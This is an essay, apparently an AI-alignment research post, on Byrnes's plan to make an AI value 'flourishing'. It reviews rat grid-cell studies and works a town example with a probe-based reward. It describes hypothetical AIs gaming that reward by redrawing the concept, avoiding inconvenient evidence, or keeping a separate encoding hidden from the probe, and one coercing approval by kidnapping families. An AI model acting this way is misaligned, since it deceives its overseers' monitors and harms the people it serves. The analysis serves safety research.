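Another commenter proposes keeping all the weights fixed and training the prompt instead. An automated process would rewrite the model's instructions to earn more reward, and developers would read the result and remove anything they disliked. The concepts would stay the same, at least in the weights. The proposal depends on the instructions staying in plain language and on the model understanding them as the developers do.

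### Reward and maps in the rat brain

The argument for separation relies on the brain, so it matters whether reward changes the brain's representations. Spatial maps are a good test case because researchers can compare a neuron's activity with the animal's true position. Grid cells, in the entorhinal cortex, fire when the animal is at any of many places arranged in a hexagonal pattern, while place cells, in the hippocampus, typically fire at one place.

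Boccara, Nardin and colleagues (2019), in *The entorhinal cognitive map is attracted to goals*, trained rats to find three new hidden rewards each day. Many of the places where grid cells fired moved towards the rewards. According to IST Austria's *Grid cells create "treasure map" in rat brain* (2019), the places nearest the rewards moved most, and the grid cells kept the distortion overnight while the place cells reset. The study included four rats and 56 grid cells. Because rats spend more time near places where they expect food, the researchers resampled the data to even out the time spent in each place and simulated how each cell would have fired if only the rat's movements had changed (supplementary methods).

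Butler, Hardcastle and colleagues (2019), in *Remembered reward locations restructure entorhinal spatial maps*, compared rats that foraged for scattered food with rats that went to a remembered place for a reward. According to the Simons Foundation's *Grid Cells Encode Both Meaning and Position* (2019), the grid cells' firing pattern rotated in the second task, and cells fired more near the reward. The rat's position also became easier to decode there. The two tasks took place in different environments, so the change may not be due entirely to reward, although a grid's orientation usually stays the same across environments.

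In language-model terms, this looks mostly like relocation. Suppose a cell fires when a rat is 50 cm along a track, and after the rat finds food at 60 cm, the cell fires at 54 cm. A decoder fitted before the change will be wrong by 4 cm, but a refitted one can be as accurate as before, and Butler and colleagues' result suggests it can be more accurate near the reward. The rat can still use the map to tell where it is, even though the map is no longer evenly spaced.

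Reward may not have caused these shifts in the sense that matters for Byrnes. The location of food is a fact about the world, and recording it would help even a brain that learned only by prediction. To test this, researchers could let rats learn where two foods are, then feed them one until they lose interest in it. The map's distortion around that food probably depends on how much the rats want it if the distortion fades before they visit the place again, but probably records where the food is if it stays.

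Later experiments make it less likely that reward generally affects grid cells. In *Home, head direction stability, and grid cell distortion*, Sanguinetti-Scheck and Brecht (2020) put rats' home cages inside the test arena. Some firing locations moved towards the cage, but this seemed to come from the cage's geometry and didn't depend on the rats using the cage. Geometry can't easily explain Boccara and colleagues' result, since their rewards were hidden, but the home-cage study shows that firing locations can move towards an important place for reasons other than its importance.

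LaChance, Gross and colleagues (2025), in *Cortical dissociation of spatial reference frames during place navigation*, separated the goal from the food by training rats to enter an unmarked square, which released pellets at random places in the arena. The rats clearly preferred the square, but 81 grid cells showed no bias towards it in where or how much they fired. On the usual theory of reinforcement learning, the square should have gained value because it led to food. If it did, a place can become valuable without distorting the grid cells' map. The goal also stayed in one place, whereas Boccara and colleagues moved theirs every day, so the difference in results might come from new learning or from eating at the goal.

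A brain can also store goals alongside a map without distorting it. In *Prefrontal–thalamic goal states organize spatially aligned hippocampal maps* (2026), Golipour, Mozaffarilegha and colleagues recorded from the hippocampus while rats ran along a track and one of their goals changed. About 40% of the neurons with stable spatial tuning changed how strongly they fired, but the population encoded the goal almost at right angles to position. A position decoder trained on runs to different goals had an average error of 12.6 cm, compared with 12.7 cm for decoders trained separately for each block of runs. Silencing the nucleus reuniens, a part of the thalamus, weakened the goal signal but not the position signal. *A flexible hippocampal population code for experience relative to reward* (2025) also found that the hippocampus tracked both an animal's location and its position relative to reward.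 Only the reward-related code involved more neurons as the animals gained experience.

These results fit Byrnes's picture fairly well, but they concern places, which are much simpler than flourishing. *Mental search of concepts is supported by egocentric vector representations* (2023) is a little more relevant because it reports evidence that goals altered grid-like activity in people searching an abstract space of concepts. It doesn't show whether those people understood the concepts differently afterwards.

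### Three explanations for the same disaster

Suppose an AI that values flourishing decides to sedate everyone. Reward may have changed its concept of flourishing to include sedated people. Or the concept may always have been too vague to exclude them. Or it may have worked well in every situation the AI had met, and failed only when a new drug made people content in a way nobody had been before.

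Developers could tell these explanations apart by asking an earlier version of the AI about the same case. If that version says sedated people aren't flourishing, later training changed the concept, and a control copy trained without the reward would help show whether the reward was responsible. If the earlier version also says they are flourishing, the reward didn't cause the mistake. Developers would then test the AI on familiar cases, such as people who are calm only because they have given up. Mistakes on those cases would suggest that the concept was never precise enough. If the AI judges them well, that would suggest that the drug case was too different from what it had learned.

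Byrnes describes the concept as imprecise from the start, a loose bundle of associations whose details are hard to predict. Such bundles can be odd, as in open models that confuse moral with grammatical quality. An AI that values *human* flourishing might stop people from enhancing themselves, because enhanced people match the concept less well. Byrnes still prefers human flourishing to "coherent extrapolated volition", roughly what humanity would want if it knew more and had thought longer. He can picture examples of flourishing, but he couldn't say whether a given future matched the more abstract ideal.

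### Too much learning and too little

Byrnes had become more pessimistic about his plan by August 2025, when he wrote *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*. If reward keeps updating an AI's desires, they come to match the reward too closely, including its flaws, which Byrnes calls over-sculpting. An AI whose reward includes human approval might force people to approve by kidnapping their families. Its concept of flourishing could still be intact, but the AI would no longer care about flourishing.

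The 2023 plan avoids this by fixing the desire in place, which Byrnes now sees as an extreme case of under-sculpting. The AI has to keep learning about the world, and its concepts will change as it learns, even without further reward. Eventually it will consider actions that fit some parts of a concept but not others. Byrnes's example is persuading an unhappy religious fundamentalist to give up their faith. A person would think about the case and consult their feelings, but an AI whose desires no longer update might decide almost at random, or replace the old concept with new ones that it doesn't value.

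People may get around this by updating some desires only in certain situations. In another of Byrnes's thought experiments, a supernatural being offers him a small bubble tea in exchange for vaporising a planet of happy aliens. He would refuse, even though nobody would ever find out. His explanation is that the brain learns to recognise other people and feel compassion for them when they are physically present. When they are absent, this learning stops, but the brain still responds to the thought of them. People therefore don't unlearn compassion each time they get away with harming someone they can't see.

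Similarly, an AI's probe for flourishing could keep learning from cases that people had checked, and stay fixed while the AI judged unchecked ones. The updated probes for harmful text were somewhat like this, since they kept learning from stored answers with known labels. But this arrangement protects only the probe's standards, which are only as good as the checked cases.

### Do current models already generalise well enough?

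Byrnes warns that the concept of flourishing seems to generalise better than it does because people use the word partly as a synonym for "good". When people judge whether a strange future would count as flourishing, they draw on their whole moral sense. If the future seems bad, they say it isn't flourishing, so the concept rarely seems to fail. An AI without human moral instincts would have only its learned associations to judge by.

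A commenter on Byrnes's 2025 post raises a good objection to the claim that an AI needs something like human social instincts to extend moral concepts sensibly. Models such as Claude Opus already reason in detail about somewhat unfamiliar moral situations. On this view, much of morality comes from culture and argument, which a model can learn from text. Instincts alone also do little to extend people's moral concepts. For most of history, slavery troubled almost nobody, including people who saw slaves suffer every day.

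Byrnes anticipates part of this reply. He grants that language models handle strange science-fiction cases well, but says these cases aren't really new to them, because the internet is full of science fiction and people's reactions to it. One could test this by training a model only on text written before some moral question arose, such as whether a person on a ventilator with no brain activity is alive. If its answers resembled the ones people reached later, after long argument, that would be evidence that a model's moral concepts can extend beyond its training text.

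Even a model that passed might not be safe to optimise against. Suppose its concept of flourishing rates 9,990 out of 10,000 possible plans correctly, but rates the other ten, all harmful, above every good plan. It would be 99.9% accurate on plans picked at random, yet an AI that chose the highest-rated plan would choose a harmful one. Moral quizzes measure accuracy on typical plans, so a high score wouldn't show that the plans the concept rates highest are good.

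Some concepts might hold up under this pressure better than others. Byrnes would want one that stays clear in every future the AI could bring about, is safe for a powerful AI to pursue single-mindedly, and is useful enough to help protect society from other dangerous AIs. He knows of no concept that meets all three conditions. A commenter on his 2026 post suggests that people can't easily distort their idea of what others feel just to feel better, because they need it to be accurate for many purposes. Byrnes replies that the idea can stay accurate while losing its connection to desire. A factory owner might know exactly how miserable the workers are but avoid picturing it when setting their hours. The same could happen in an AI if it used one encoding to predict people while a probe read another.

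### An AI that is rewarded for believing people are flourishing

The difficulties are easier to compare in a single case. Suppose an AI looks after a town of 100 people, 60 of whom are flourishing as its developers understand the word. A probe reads what share of the town the AI believes to be flourishing, and the reward equals that share. The AI could increase it in three ways:

- It improves people's lives, and five more people flourish.
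- It comes to count 20 lonely but quiet people as flourishing.
- It stops gathering news from the poorer half of the town, where 20 of 50 people flourish, and judges the whole town by the richer half, where 40 of 50 do.

To tell which has happened, the developers keep a copy of the AI from before the reward. They give it the evidence that the trained AI has collected, and then a full survey of the town:

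| | Trained AI's belief | Old copy, AI's evidence | Old copy, full survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Better lives | 65% | 65% | 65% |
| Redrawn concept | 80% | 60% | 60% |
| Avoided evidence | 80% | 80% | 60% |

Of the three options, helping people increases the reward least. Whether the AI finds the other two depends on how it learns. If a language model is trained by differentiating a penalty or bonus on its own activations, the gradient can change the concept directly. If beliefs and desires are kept separate, the concept would have to change through experience, and training the AI to predict accurately would counteract some of that change. An AI that counts lonely people as flourishing will fail to predict their complaints. But it could avoid this error by keeping two concepts, one for predicting what people say and another that the probe reads.

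Avoiding evidence changes an AI's beliefs only if the AI fails to correct for it. A careful reasoner that knew it had stopped listening to the poorer half would still believe 60%. The person who read 50 stories about violent socialists also had to avoid thinking about how they had found the stories.

Byrnes's original plan is partly protected against this. He argues that someone who loves the moon wouldn't arrange to mistake a paper circle on the ceiling for it, because they would judge that arrangement by what they value now, which is the real moon. Similarly, an AI that already values flourishing should reject a plan to ignore people who aren't flourishing. But an AI that keeps learning from reward can come to ignore them without planning to. On days when it happens to skip the reports from the poorer half, it receives more reward, so skipping them gains some value, as cheerful reports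 did in the earlier calculation, and after enough such days it becomes a habit.

An AI with foresight might prevent this. Byrnes avoids cigarettes because he doesn't want to start wanting them, and an AI could avoid selective news for the same reason. It would have to already value flourishing and see the danger before the habit formed. The developers could also remove the temptation by choosing the evidence themselves. For instance, they could base each reward on a random sample of townspeople and have the old copy judge that sample. The trained AI could then gain no reward by changing its concept or ignoring the poorer half.

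Neither measure helps if the old copy's concept is wrong. Suppose a new drug leaves 30 of the 40 unhappy people content but without friends, work or plans. If the old copy counts them as flourishing, all three columns of the table rise to 90%. The developers would discover the mistake only if someone visited those 30 people and concluded that they weren't flourishing.
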